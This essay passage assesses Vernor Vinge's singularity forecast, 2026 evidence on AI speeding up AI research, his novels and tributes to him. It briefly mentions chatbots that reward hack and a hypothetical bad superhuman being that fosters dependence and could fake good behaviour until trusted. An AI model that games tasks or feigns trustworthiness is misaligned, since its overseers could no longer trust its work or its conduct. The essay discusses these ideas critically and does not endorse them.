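This was a fair judgement on what he had quoted. The thirty years ran out at the end of March 2023, and by then nobody had built a superhuman mind and the human era had not ended. In the body of the essay, Vinge had said that superhuman intelligence would itself be created within those thirty years, so the claim failed on that reading. In the abstract he promised only the means to create it, and someone could argue that the means existed in 2023 if scaling up and refining the methods behind GPT-4 turns out to produce superhuman intelligence.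 But methods that nobody yet knows how to use for this purpose hardly count as the means.

Part of the forecast, as Sandomir reported it, did come true. He wrote that in 2000 Vinge had told the radio programme *Fresh Air* that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, led to a "crossover point" where computers would match human intellectual power, "assuming someone can program them". In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec had estimated the power of a brain at about ten trillion operations a second. One high-end AI chip of 2023 exceeds that several times over. If Moravec's figure is anywhere near right, the hardware arrived on time, and what was missing in 2023 was the programming, which Vinge had made a condition of his forecast.

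Popular Science gave two conflicting verdicts. It wrote that Vinge's visions had "arguably borne out almost to the exact year", citing recent advances in AI. Two paragraphs later it wrote that many critics had argued, "often convincingly", that true artificial general intelligence remained out of reach and might be impossible. The term usually means a machine that can do the whole range of human mental work. If such a machine is impossible, Vinge's forecast of something better than human has not come true.

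The magazine got around this by crediting Vinge with a second prediction. It argued that even without a singularity, he had foreseen the present "glut of technical riches never properly absorbed". Vinge did write that phrase, but he was describing the alternative to his forecast, so counting both outcomes as successes does not test the forecast.

CoinDesk incorrectly reported that Vinge had expected the singularity between 2020 and 2040. His own range ended in 2030, so the error gives his prediction ten more years to come true.

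Neither the Times nor Popular Science mentioned Vinge's actual window, which ran until 2030. It was easy to miss, because the thirty-year claim is in the first sentence of the abstract and the window is in a parenthesis further on. Vinge also worded the window more modestly, saying only that a date outside it would surprise him. The Times's verdict settles only the thirty-year claim, and its obituary did not tell readers in 2024 that Vinge's window was still open.

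### The same verdicts in late 2026

Popular Science's "often convincingly" has held up worst. Doubt about AGI was respectable in March 2024, and some people still hold it, but there is now much more evidence against the strong claim that AGI is out of reach. AI systems now produce mathematics that had defeated the best human mathematicians. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google study, mentions two examples in passing. One is computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs.

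Some evidence also supports the mechanism that Vinge took from I. J. Good, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct test so far. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing performance data on released and unreleased models, along with figures for computing power and staff, and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

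The estimate is uncertain for several reasons. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the lower figure would be barely any speed-up. It drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The tasks have clear right answers, which much real work doesn't. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential material from the published text, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings anyway. These caveats are missing from short press summaries, such as the line in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

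Even a speed-up in the middle of that range would be awkward for anyone who dismissed Vinge in 2024, and slightly awkward for Vinge himself. His essay predicted runaway progress once minds greater than human were driving it, but the systems at Anthropic appear to be speeding up their own development before anyone has agreed that they are greater than human.

How well AI systems perform depends on the task, and some that contribute to famous proofs still fail questions that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly at the first attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.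 The researchers deliberately made failure more likely by keeping only starting questions that at least one of five models from earlier in the year had got wrong.

Vinge defined his terms in two ways, and a model's failure to count mugs matters under only one of them. In 1993 he asked for a mind that clearly surpasses the best human thinkers, which a system might do in mathematics while making mistakes with pictures. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a 2010 talk, describes creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". As of November 2026, no model meets that standard. Runaway improvement does not depend on meeting it, however, because Good's argument requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and such a machine could be quite bad at counting mugs. So the Times's "has not come true" remains correct at the end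 of 2026 on the stricter definition, but someone who prefers the looser one can now plausibly dispute it, which was hard to do in 2024.

Whether Vinge's prediction will come true by 2030 is undecided, and informed people disagree widely about it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic investigation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that if the acceleration compounds, with each round of research producing models that speed up the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) drew a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. He stressed that METR's team had observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong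 or that a bottleneck could still appear. Both forecasts would put superintelligence well before 2030, but they depend on the acceleration compounding, and a single measured doubling cannot show whether another will follow.

The economist John Quiggin takes the opposing view. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), he adapted the old joke about fusion power and wrote in October that superhuman AI is twenty years away. He argues that the economic effect depends on how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper. If use grows faster than the price falls, spending on computing takes up a growing share of the economy. If use grows more slowly, that share shrinks, however good the machines are. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), posted at the end of November, describes two possible futures. In one, superintelligent agents arrive and AI takes over the economy.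 In the other, AI transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves most others much as they were. Quiggin found the second "a bit more plausible", but added that "no one can tell for sure".

Quiggin's argument is only indirectly relevant to Vinge's date. Vinge forecast when superhuman intelligence would exist, not how much companies would earn from it. A superhuman mathematician could appear in 2029 even if spending on data centres were falling. Quiggin's evidence is more relevant to how soon ordinary life would change. Vinge's fiction is a useful warning on that question, because he usually expected technology to spread faster than it did.

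It may be hard to tell when the question has been answered. A second team at METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, published a 2026 paper titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Vinge's window closes at the end of 2030.

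## Science-fiction writers on Vinge the novelist

In a post on Flogging Babel the day after Vinge died, Michael Swanwick guessed that people would remember Vinge best for the singularity and, to a lesser degree, for the first convincing picture of cyberspace. He granted that these were no small things, but thought Vinge "should be chiefly celebrated for his novels". A few days earlier, Swanwick had brought a copy of *Rainbows End* home from a conference and given it to his son, who was delighted. Swanwick wanted readers to remember Vinge with the same delight.

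Swanwick had only talked with Vinge now and then, so he was not writing as a friend, but he was familiar with the idea of the singularity. Vinge's 1993 essay raises the possibility that the internet might wake up along with all mankind, adds that even this could be a nightmare, and cites Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers* for the point. Swanwick had therefore written about such an event and still ranked Vinge's novels above the idea. His short post gives little argument for this ranking. Other writers offered some in their tributes, though several leaned toward the opposite view.

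### Ideas, storytelling and kindness

Much of the praise from science-fiction writers was for Vinge's ideas. The novelist Cat Rambo called his work "prescient" in the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association's *In Memoriam* (2024). John Scalzi wrote, in a tribute quoted by Reactor, that the singularity is now so common in science fiction and the technology industry that it doesn't feel as if anybody thought of it. Swanwick called Vinge one of the field's best "idea people", whose inventions included a galaxy that limits thought and city buses with sensors that detect new diseases early.

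Even the writers' own association introduced Vinge with the singularity. Its notice lists his five award-winning titles without describing their plots, but spends a paragraph on the singularity, which it presents as a point after which humans cannot turn back from the decisions of the intelligences they have made. Vinge's own definition was about humans losing the ability to foresee what comes next, not losing control. Locus also put the concept ahead of his "gripping hard science fiction".

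The software entrepreneur Brad Templeton made the most ambitious claim for Vinge's ideas. In Brad Ideas' *Vernor Vinge, the greatest SF writer, 1944-2024* (2024), he gave his friend that title, while allowing that other writers might have "spun better prose". In Brad Ideas' *What makes great science fiction, and why Vernor was the best*, he defended the choice by arguing that the best science fiction describes things that could become real, gives readers new thoughts about the future, and sometimes changes that future. He rates Vinge highly by this standard, listing eighteen subjects that Vinge explored, from mind uploading to trade between stars without faster-than-light ships. He reports that the leaders of Google Glass, a project to make computerised spectacles, gave copies of *Rainbows End* to their team.

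His ranking is less convincing. He starts with the writers who have won the most Hugos for best novel, then excludes N. K. Jemisin because her winning trilogy is fantasy and Lois McMaster Bujold because hers is partly "fantasy in disguise". He says this leaves only Robert Heinlein and Vinge. But his list also included Connie Willis, who shared the 1993 prize with Vinge, and he omits her without explanation. A reader who cares more about character than about the future of technology would also have little reason to accept the test.

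Rich Horton made the better case for Vinge as a storyteller in Black Gate's *Vernor Vinge, October 2, 1944 — March 20, 2024* (2024). Horton, a critic who had never met Vinge, admired his "emotionally powerful story arcs" and his effective, sometimes beautiful prose as much as his speculation. His favourite Vinge story, ahead of all the prize-winners, was possibly "The Blabber", a 1988 novella with an early version of the Zones of Thought. He also thought Vinge would have been an appropriate recipient of the association's career award, Grand Master. On Noahpinion, Noah Smith credited Vinge with an emotional depth that very few science-fiction authors can match. One reader at File 770 complained that calling the books "hard" science fiction understates how important the characters are.

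Critics have not always agreed. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction refers to "Vinge's usual coldness" in discussing the two novels about stasis fields, and finds an "essential chill" as early as his second book. Commenting on a 2009 essay about *Marooned in Realtime*, one reader objected that Vinge makes his villains so monstrous that the heroes look good merely by opposing them, and that his female characters exist mostly to give the heroes something to grieve over. The reader made an exception for *Marooned in Realtime*, because a murder mystery has to hide its villain until the end. Other readers could not warm to Robert Gu, the old poet at the centre of *Rainbows End*.

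Vinge agreed with the critics, at least about his early work. He told Blaschke that he had started out strong in science and weak in "characterization, literature, etc.", and had tried to build on his strengths while he worked on the rest. He joked that he had kept improving for thirty years only because he wrote so little that his whole career equaled four or five years of anyone else's. In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, an interview from the time of his last novel, he again named character as his greatest weakness but thought he had improved. The dates partly support him. The Encyclopedia's remarks about coldness mainly concern the books up to 1986, and Horton's highest praise is for work from 1988 onward. Vinge's next three novels, published in 1992, 1999 and 2006, all won the Hugo.

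Several people remembered his kindness, which has no bearing on whether the novels are good but helps to explain the warmth of the tributes. Scalzi thanked him for being kind "in the early days of my career" and ever after. SF Encyclopedia wrote that meeting him was always a pleasure. Tributes seldom mention rudeness, so general remarks like these are weak evidence. Cory Doctorow gave SFWA a more specific account of his first signing, where he sat with a magazine containing his first published story. Nobody wanted it signed, while the queue for Vinge, at the same table, stretched out of the hall. Afterwards Vinge told him that he still did events that nobody came to, and that "Any time even one person comes to your event, that's a success."

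Fans had similar memories. William Stoddard, who wrote role-playing games, recalled in a comment on Black Gate that Vinge once spent most of an hour explaining what kinds of catastrophe would be typical of the advanced civilisations in *A Deepness in the Sky*. The Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) called his writing "inescapably fannish" and said he "was never going to be a household name outside of the genre". Swanwick could still be right that the singularity is a household word, since the term can be better known than Vinge.

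### How to write past the singularity

Swanwick might have strengthened his case by looking at how the novels work, because the singularity was a practical problem for Vinge as a writer long before it made his reputation. Vinge believed that any honest extrapolation from present technology soon leads to the kind of mind that John W. Campbell had told him nobody could write about. In the 1993 essay he wrote that hard science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, he argued, but it was now close enough to rule out even an empire within the solar system.

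Vinge loved Olaf Stapledon's histories of the far future, but he told Blaschke that the singularity conflicted with the interstellar empires he liked to write about. He said this was sad because "the present-day audience and I are not post-human". He could have ignored the problem, as most space adventures do, but then he would have been writing about a future he thought impossible. So his stories needed something to explain why human beings still mattered. A huge disaster would be enough, and he had suggested one in 1983. He also said that readers could often spot where other writers of hard science fiction had added something to keep the background intelligible.

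*The Peace War* (1984) and *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) both feature the bobble, an impenetrable stasis field. The first book is about the people who use bobbles to control the planet and the inventors who stop them. In the second, bobbles serve as one-way time machines. According to Kirkus Reviews in 1986, humanity vanishes in the twenty-third century, and in about the year 50,000,000 Yelen Korolev is trying to gather the survivors into a society that can last. Nobody who could describe the singularity is still around, so the characters know as little about it as readers do.

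*Murder in deep time* (2009), by the novelist Jo Walton, shows how much story Vinge got out of this. Somebody interferes with a group's jump into the future so that one member, Marta, is left behind. She lives alone on an empty Earth until she dies of old age, while no time passes for her friends. The detective wakes up ages after the murder, and his best evidence is Marta's diary, which Walton never tired of rereading. One of Walton's readers recalled another episode, warning that the details might be wrong. A couple spends its life savings on the most advanced equipment before entering a bobble. Another couple goes in a few months later with supplies from a neighbourhood shop, which turn out to be far better. Vinge could show progress speeding up before the event, which his readers could understand, and leave out the event itself.

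The Zones of Thought series solves the same problem by turning the Singularity "into something spacial rather than temporal", as Vinge told Gizmodo. He told Lightspeed that this let him fit several kinds of hard science fiction into one universe instead of spreading them over a succession of eras.

| Zone, from the centre outward | What is possible there | What Vinge could write about it |
|---|---|---|
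| Unthinking Depths | Not even human-level intelligence | Very little; he called it "essentially intractable" |
| Slow Zone, which includes Earth | Human-level minds, but nothing faster than light | Long voyages between stars |
| Beyond | Faster-than-light travel, but no superhuman minds | Space opera with human-sized characters |
| Transcend | Superhuman minds | The singularity |

Vinge kept the godlike minds of his own idea in the story, but they live somewhere else. When one of them speaks in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, it refuses to help the humans against the Blight, the hostile mind they have woken. Vinge told Gizmodo that its reasons were like those of a homeowner who doesn't want a shooting match with a neighbour who is poisoning the plants. The comparison is funny, but it also shows the limit of the method. The Zones keep superhuman minds at a distance, but once one of them talks, its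 author has to give it thoughts that a human could have.

"Of course, the Zones notion is just a fiction to make these stories possible," Vinge told McCauley (2009) in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*. Templeton, though interested in ideas that bear on the real future, also classed the Zones as "fantasy concepts" and called them mostly a plot device.

*A Deepness in the Sky* was also constrained by the first book, whose galactic network resembled Usenet, the text-only discussion system of the 1980s. Vinge justified this by arguing that nobody knows how much data a faster-than-light link could carry. Then the World Wide Web arrived while he was writing *Deepness*, which takes place some 30,000 years earlier. In Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* (1999), he admitted he had "a big problem". Readers would find it odd if the earlier civilisation had the better internet, so he took out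 anything like it.

He also took out thinking machines, for a better reason than consistency. He told Salon that the novel shows a universe in which "the technological optimists are not right", where computers improve only up to a certain level and very large software problems stay unsolved. He suspected that most people already believed they lived in such a universe. *A Finite Future* (Walton, 2011) describes what he made of this idea. His traders have medicine, cold sleep and starships, but they will never have anything better, and they call the things they cannot have "Failed Dreams". Their software is so old and layered that one profession is "programmer-archaeologist", because whatever a customer needs is probably already somewhere in the archive. Below them, a species of intelligent spiders is going through an industrial revolution and assumes that progress has no end.

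Readers of both novels know that the spiders' planet lies close to the border of the Beyond, where much of what the traders have given up on is possible. At the end Pham Nuwen, the trader who most wants more than the Slow Zone allows, sets off in the wrong direction. Vinge needed the Slow Zone's limit on technology for technical reasons, and it became the source of the book's irony. Machine translation was one of the Failed Dreams, but chatbots could do it by the time Vinge died, so real technology had already passed the limit in that respect.

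Walton thinks the singularity is "completely kooky", but she believes that having to write around it led Vinge to "one of the coolest universes ever", much as the demands of verse led Keats and Frost to some of their best lines. Her essays appeared on Tor.com, then run by Vinge's publisher, but a publisher gains nothing from having an author's central belief called kooky. She supports Swanwick's case by showing that a reader can reject the forecast entirely and still value the novels.

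### Did the fiction make him father of the singularity?

Noah Smith made nearly the opposite case from Swanwick's. On Noahpinion, he granted that Vinge was not the first to imagine runaway machine intelligence, though he credited von Neumann when the credit belongs to I. J. Good. He thought Vinge's two essays contain nearly every concept that people in AI still argue about. But he wrote that "what really made Vinge the father of the Singularity was his fiction", above all *True Names*, which supplied many of the standard tropes about AI and virtual worlds and led computer scientists to write essays about it.

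If Smith is right, Swanwick was asking people to choose between two things that were never separate. *True Names* is a weak example, however. It made Vinge's name as a writer about networks and contains a dangerous AI, but his version of the singularity was distinctive because nobody can see past it, and *Marooned in Realtime* dramatises this far better. Walton's 2009 essay describes *Marooned* as the book that "introduces the idea of the Singularity". She was wrong, because the Omni column appeared three years earlier, but her mistake supports Smith, since a well-read novelist remembered meeting the idea in a novel. Outside science fiction, the evidence favours Vinge's essay, since that is what the newspapers quoted in 2024.

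Smith, an economist by training, also read the novels as a series of theories about where technology comes from. In *The Peace War*, inventions simply appear, made by talented people in garages despite bureaucrats' efforts to stop them. Smith once joked that it was "Real Business Cycles: The Novel", after a school of economics that treats new technology as coming from outside the economy. *A Deepness in the Sky* still has brilliant inventors, but they depend on military money, which makes it "Endogenous Growth Theory: The Novel", after the theory that progress depends on what a society invests in it. Smith took the spiders, who must hibernate for years at a time, as a metaphor for the slowdown in technology after the 1970s. By *Rainbows End*, the military is protecting peaceful progress from terrorists.

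He tied this to a change in Vinge's politics, from the anarchist libertarianism of the 1980s stories to a more favourable view of government. The books show this change, but it is harder to find in Vinge's own statements, and he could have given the army a useful job in one plot without changing his mind about armies. In 2009 Vinge told McCauley that he thought the long-term trend was "toward greater individual freedom". Stoddard remembered that when Vinge accepted a lifetime award from a libertarian society in 2014, he talked about his debt to David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for doing without the state.

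The metaphor of the sleeping spiders is Smith's, and Vinge explained the book as a universe with a limit on software. But Smith was right that the novels are really about technological change. *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point. It argues that most science fiction shows technology that is advanced but static, and that Vinge avoids this by putting a species undergoing rapid change alongside one that is far ahead of it.

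The novels complement Vinge's forecasts but are not forecasts themselves. They contradict one another, and he made up the physics behind both the bobbles and the Zones. He told Lightspeed that a science-fiction writer with some idea of what the future will be like should also work out a scenario "where it doesn't happen" and explain plausibly why not. *A Deepness in the Sky* does this by imagining a future in which the singularity never comes, a possibility the 1993 essay had treated in one paragraph.

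So Smith refutes part of Swanwick's contrast, since Vinge could not have written these novels without believing in the singularity, and they helped to spread it. The other part holds, because readers value much in the novels that has nothing to do with the singularity. The Tines of *A Fire Upon the Deep* are doglike animals that become intelligent only in packs of a few members, so that one person has several bodies. They came from a box of stray ideas that Vinge kept, after he noticed that group minds in fiction nearly always had very large numbers of members. He made them resemble dogs because readers already know how dogs behave, alone and in packs, so he could leave a great deal unexplained. In a 2008 interview with Locus, he said that he found the Tines the most attractive part of the book, and thought most readers did too. One reader who commented on Ottinger (2011), *A Chat with Vernor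 Vinge*, had always taken the singularity as a thought experiment and was surprised to learn that Vinge believed in it.

### The sequel to *Rainbows End*

Accounts of Vinge's last years as a writer differ slightly. Horton knew that Vinge had retired from writing but not that he was ill, and kept hoping for one more novel. Stoddard also described him as retired. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says, in a regretful entry, that he "fell silent after 2011", apart from the two very short stories in Nature. Vinge had also talked about writing a sequel to *Rainbows End*, which gave people some reason to think he was working on one.

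In the 2008 interview, Vinge told Locus that the novel "certainly cries out for a sequel" and that he hoped to write it eventually, though waiting ten years might be a good idea. In August 2011, shortly before *The Children of the Sky* came out, he told Ottinger that he was deciding whether to set his next book in the near or far future, and that he was desperate to learn how to write something shorter. In 2012 he still had ideas for both settings. Readers wanted him to continue *The Children of the Sky*, which had ended with the Blight's fleet still on its way.

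None of these plans amounts to a manuscript. The Encyclopedia's bibliography, updated in January 2026, lists no posthumous novel. Ten years after the Locus interview was 2018, when Vinge was in his seventies and a year past his last published story.

He had also explained why this book would be hard to write. He said near-future novels risk "having actual events eat your lunch". The Zones had protected his far-future fiction from that risk, but he had no comparable device for San Diego in the 2030s. *Rainbows End* took him about five years, and he worried that the news would make it look silly before he could hand it in. Its plot involves a scheme to digitise a university library by shredding the books. While he was writing, Google began digitising libraries without shredding anything. Vinge kept the shredding and added a conversation in which one character says "I thought people already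 did this" and another explains the difference. A sequel would have needed many more changes of that kind, since by 2009 he thought the first book was becoming ordinary to readers "painfully fast".

### His standing since 2024

As of January 2026, the Encyclopedia's entry is still mostly about the fiction. It begins by calling him an author and professor of mathematics, discusses the novels at length, and gives the 1993 paper a single sentence. Wikipedia's article on the technological singularity presents him as a theorist instead. The two differ partly because an encyclopedia of science fiction naturally dwells on novels.

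Liptak noted in 2024 that Tor had recently reissued *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky* in a line of classics. He also admitted that he had picked up *A Deepness in the Sky* as a teenager and, decades later, had still not read it, though he wrote warmly about Vinge's influence. Swanwick feared roughly this fate for Vinge, that people would admire his influence without reading his novels.

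In July 2026, after OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity", the general-interest site Mental Floss published a reading list on the subject that treats Vinge purely as a novelist. *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026) puts *A Fire Upon the Deep* third, behind Charles Stross's *Accelerando* and Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. Its introduction explains where the idea of the singularity came from without mentioning Vinge, and credits Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book with making it seem feasible. The list is billed as seven books in which the singularity occurs, but Vinge designed the setting of his novel so that most of its characters could live where it can't.

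## AI risk forums and transhumanists on Vinge as a founder

LessWrong users could value both Vinge's novels and his forecast. The forum grew out of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who became the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, and many of its users thought they might live to see the singularity. Some of those who wrote about Vinge in March 2024 went further than the newspapers and credited him with shaping how their community thinks. Texts from well before his death can be used to test that claim.

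### The discussion under Sotala's post

Sotala's post of 21 March was mostly a passage copied from Ars Technica, so the tributes are in the comments. One person regretted that the site had no black bar like the one Hacker News puts at the top of its pages to mourn people important to programmers. Another wrote "Singularituri te salutant" ("those about to go through the singularity salute you"), a play on the gladiators' "those about to die salute you". A reader who had never met Vinge called him a great influence "on the path to rationality".

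The longest tribute was a comment by a user who had written it separately, then found that Sotala had posted first. The user described Vinge as a "major influence over the entire culture of the LW community". They had met him more than once, the last time at a conference where he did not recognise them.

The user's best evidence for this was the word "godshatter". In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a dying godlike mind packs as much of itself as it can into a human character's head, and the part that fits is called godshatter. Yudkowsky borrowed the word for his 2007 essay "Thou Art Godshatter", where he argued that evolution selected only for reproduction but left people with many separate desires, which they pursue for their own sake. The memorial points out that the essay never defines the word, presumably because readers already knew it.

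Yudkowsky's borrowing of the word "godshatter" from Vinge counts for more than the posthumous praise, because it dates from 2007. It also has some bearing on AI risk. Yudkowsky's case for worry depends partly on the claim that human values are too complex for anyone to write down as a goal for a machine, and he developed that claim in several places, including the godshatter essay. But he took only the word from Vinge there, and the argument about evolution was his own.

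The memorial is less reliable on dates. Its author named *Rainbows End* as Vinge's last major work, overlooking his 2011 novel. The author also remembered Vinge moving his window for the singularity to roughly 2012–2035 in the mid-2000s, but Vinge's notes from July 2010 still give 2005–2030. The author's own window ran from June 2024 to about 2029. As an example of going too far, the memorial mentions Heinz von Foerster's prediction that the Earth's GDP would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, had fitted his curve in 1960 to world population, not GDP. Vinge also said he did not mean this kind of singularity, since his did not require any quantity to become infinite.

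Another commenter called *A Fire Upon the Deep* "literally life-changing" and wondered how many Everett branches (the parallel worlds of one interpretation of quantum mechanics) had someone like Vinge to draw attention to the singularity so skilfully and so early. The commenter also credited him with urging people to plan for it, both as a society and as individuals, but lamented that "the world has largely squandered the opportunity he gave us".

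Vinge's texts support the claim about urging, the 1993 essay much more strongly than the novel. In the essay's abstract, Vinge asked whether such progress can be avoided and, if not, whether people can guide events so that they survive. The complaint about a squandered opportunity is harsh but defensible, and the qualifier "largely" is about right. By March 2024 the heads of the leading laboratories had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction risk and governments had held one summit on AI safety, but the laboratories had continued to build larger models.

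All of this testimony comes from a handful of people who chose to write under a death notice. It shows that Vinge mattered a lot to them, but not whether concern about AI would have arisen without him.

### A rule about good and bad beings

The memorial also describes an idea that Vinge seems never to have published. In about 2009 he gave a talk to a little more than a dozen people in a classroom at San Diego State University. As recalled in the memorial, he talked about trying to see into the singularity and through it, and he had become interested in fantasy ideas that hard science fiction might be able to use, such as demonology. Anyone who summons a spirit needs to know whether it is a good one, and people dealing with a superhuman mind would have the same problem.

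The author considered the usual answers and found them weak. Judging beings by the results of their actions works only after they have acted. Religions tend to recommend a leap of faith. Some programmers would write the code from scratch so that it does what its label says, and then label it good.

Vinge suggested looking at how a being affects the people who deal with it. According to the memorial, he thought that bad beings "nearly always optimize for engagement" and try to become an ever larger part of your OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the American fighter pilot John Boyd's term for the cycle in which a person takes in a situation and responds to it. Good beings send you away better than you were before and free to choose your own direction. The memorial's author drew from this the general principle that, other things being equal, it is bad to make others depend on you more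 and more deeply, and credited Vinge with this insight about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people intend.

One reader was impressed at first but became less sure after talking it over with a friend. The reader's doubt was that children enmesh themselves in their parents' decisions and lovers want to be part of each other's, yet neither is evil. The reader thought this objection could be partly answered, since parents want their children to leave eventually and lovers, one hopes, want each other to become stronger. A second reader suggested that the main problem with bad things is that they make people react without reflecting. The first agreed that this describes scrolling through TikTok or playing slot machines, but thought the explanation was incomplete because an ideology can capture people too.

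Vinge's own novel contains a harder case than either of these. The mind that leaves godshatter in Pham Nuwen influences his decisions about as deeply as anything could, and he dies carrying out its plan. Yet it is on the right side, and the plan stops the Blight. By Vinge's rule it would look like one of the bad ones. The rule is also weak as a test, since a bad being that knew about it could pass by sending people away until they trusted it. It works better as a description of good help.

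It is hard to say how much of the rule is Vinge's. When another reader asked whether he had ever published a version of the talk, nobody produced one, and Vinge's own list of talks has no entries for 2008 or 2009. The list includes "Species of Mind", a talk to a student computing club at San Diego State, but that was in 2013. So the attribution rests on one listener's memory, fifteen years later, of a talk the listener summed up as "demonology (as a proxy for economics?) or some such". The idea is probably Vinge's, but the listener may have supplied the vocabulary of engagement and OODA loops.

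### Cryonics and Max More's tribute

Several people in the discussion grieved that Vinge had not been cryonically preserved, which the obituaries had not mentioned. Cryonics, the preservation of a body or brain at very low temperature after death in the hope of later revival, has long had a following among rationalists and transhumanists. One commenter had checked the records of Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, the two main American providers, and concluded with a sad face that Vinge was at neither.

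A reply pointed out that the Alcor page had not changed since December 2022, so Vinge's absence from it meant nothing. Someone then said this did not inspire confidence in an organisation meant to look after bodies for decades or centuries. Another user found a page that ran up to 2024, and the critic's confidence went back up.

The better evidence was More's tribute, which commenters quoted. More wrote that, as far as he knew, Vinge had not been cryopreserved. Part of him was "upset with myself for not pushing him", but Vinge "knew about it and made his choice." More had a professional interest in cryonics, having run Alcor for most of the 2010s. As one commenter noticed, More's wording leaves open whether Vinge refused or never got round to it. Another asked whether Vinge had ever discussed cryonics, as Ray Kurzweil has, and nobody quoted Vinge doing so.

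These readers also mourned that Vinge had died before the singularity he predicted. One wrote that he had seen it coming earlier than almost anyone and would miss it even if everyone else came through safely. Another would have given up a lot to go back and improve his chances. Brad Templeton wrote on Brad Ideas that Vinge was born "late enough to predict it but too soon to reach it", unless he had slipped into one of the bobbles from his novels. This regret makes sense only to someone who takes the forecast literally. Jo Walton, who loved the novels but thought the singularity kooky, would have had no reason to feel it.

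More evidently keeps a record of his reading, and he wrote in his tribute that he read *True Names* in 1987, *Marooned in Realtime* in May 1989 and *A Fire Upon the Deep* in February 1993. In 1988 he co-founded *Extropy*, the magazine around which modern transhumanism took shape, so at least one founder of the movement was reading Vinge while founding it. The politics of Vinge's fiction attracted him too, and he singled out the libertarian background of "The Ungoverned" and *The Peace War*. He also mentioned that Hal Finney, a cryptographer who received the first Bitcoin payment and whose body is now at Alcor, had reviewed *Rainbows End* for *Extropy*'s online successor.

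Unlike some of the newspapers, More took care to define the singularity. He wrote that it is "really several concepts" and used a 1997 interview to identify Vinge's. He remembered Vinge as a pioneer of transhumanism and a lovely person. More did not himself write about danger from AI, so his tribute is good evidence that Vinge influenced the transhumanists but no evidence that he founded the field of AI risk.

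### The novels after chatbots

Some readers of the Zones of Thought books saw Vinge as a different kind of founder, a novelist who had described AI systems that did not yet exist. A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum reviewed two of the books. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good it can with its money and time, and it has paid for much of the research on AI risk. The reviewer was struck by the programmer-archaeologists of *A Deepness in the Sky*. Their work reminded the reviewer of prompt engineering, the craft of wording a request so that a language model gives a useful answer. Much of humanity's written knowledge is in the model, but getting it out takes skill.

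The reviewer also thought that the Focused, the novel's enslaved specialists, had come to resemble language models, because they are obsessive, capable and strangely human, and their masters struggle to keep them on the right task. The reviewer called this relevance "inadvertent". In the book, the Focused exist because machines are too rigid to do creative work, a premise the reviewer found less plausible in 2024.

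*LLMs through the eyes of Vinge* (2026), a LessWrong post, goes much further and describes Focus as a technology for turning humans into language models. It says the Focused resemble chatbots in the work they do, from translation to programming, and in their faults, since both make things up and "reward hack", or score well on a task without doing what the person who set it wanted.

The post is more persuasive on *The Children of the Sky*. Its young refugees grew up with what they call thinking tools, machines close to superhuman intelligence, and are stuck on a planet where the best computer is a spaceship that has lost most of its abilities. They never learned to program because they thought writing algorithms by hand was for small children. When they discover that the ship cannot simply produce a cure for a sick friend, they start a political rebellion to get their tools back, whatever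 the risk. The post's author, who uses AI to think and work, sympathised with them.

In the comments a reader objected that Vinge's AIs seemed more like agents, which pursue goals of their own, than like language models. The author replied that people now build agents out of language models, and that the resemblance is strongest in the Slow Zone. That is a large concession, because Vinge had ruled out thinking machines in the Slow Zone. He invented the Focused to take their place, and they resemble chatbots because both do clerical and intellectual work without much of a life outside it. The dependence in *The Children of the Sky* looks like foresight, but the resemblance between the Focused and chatbots looks more like luck.

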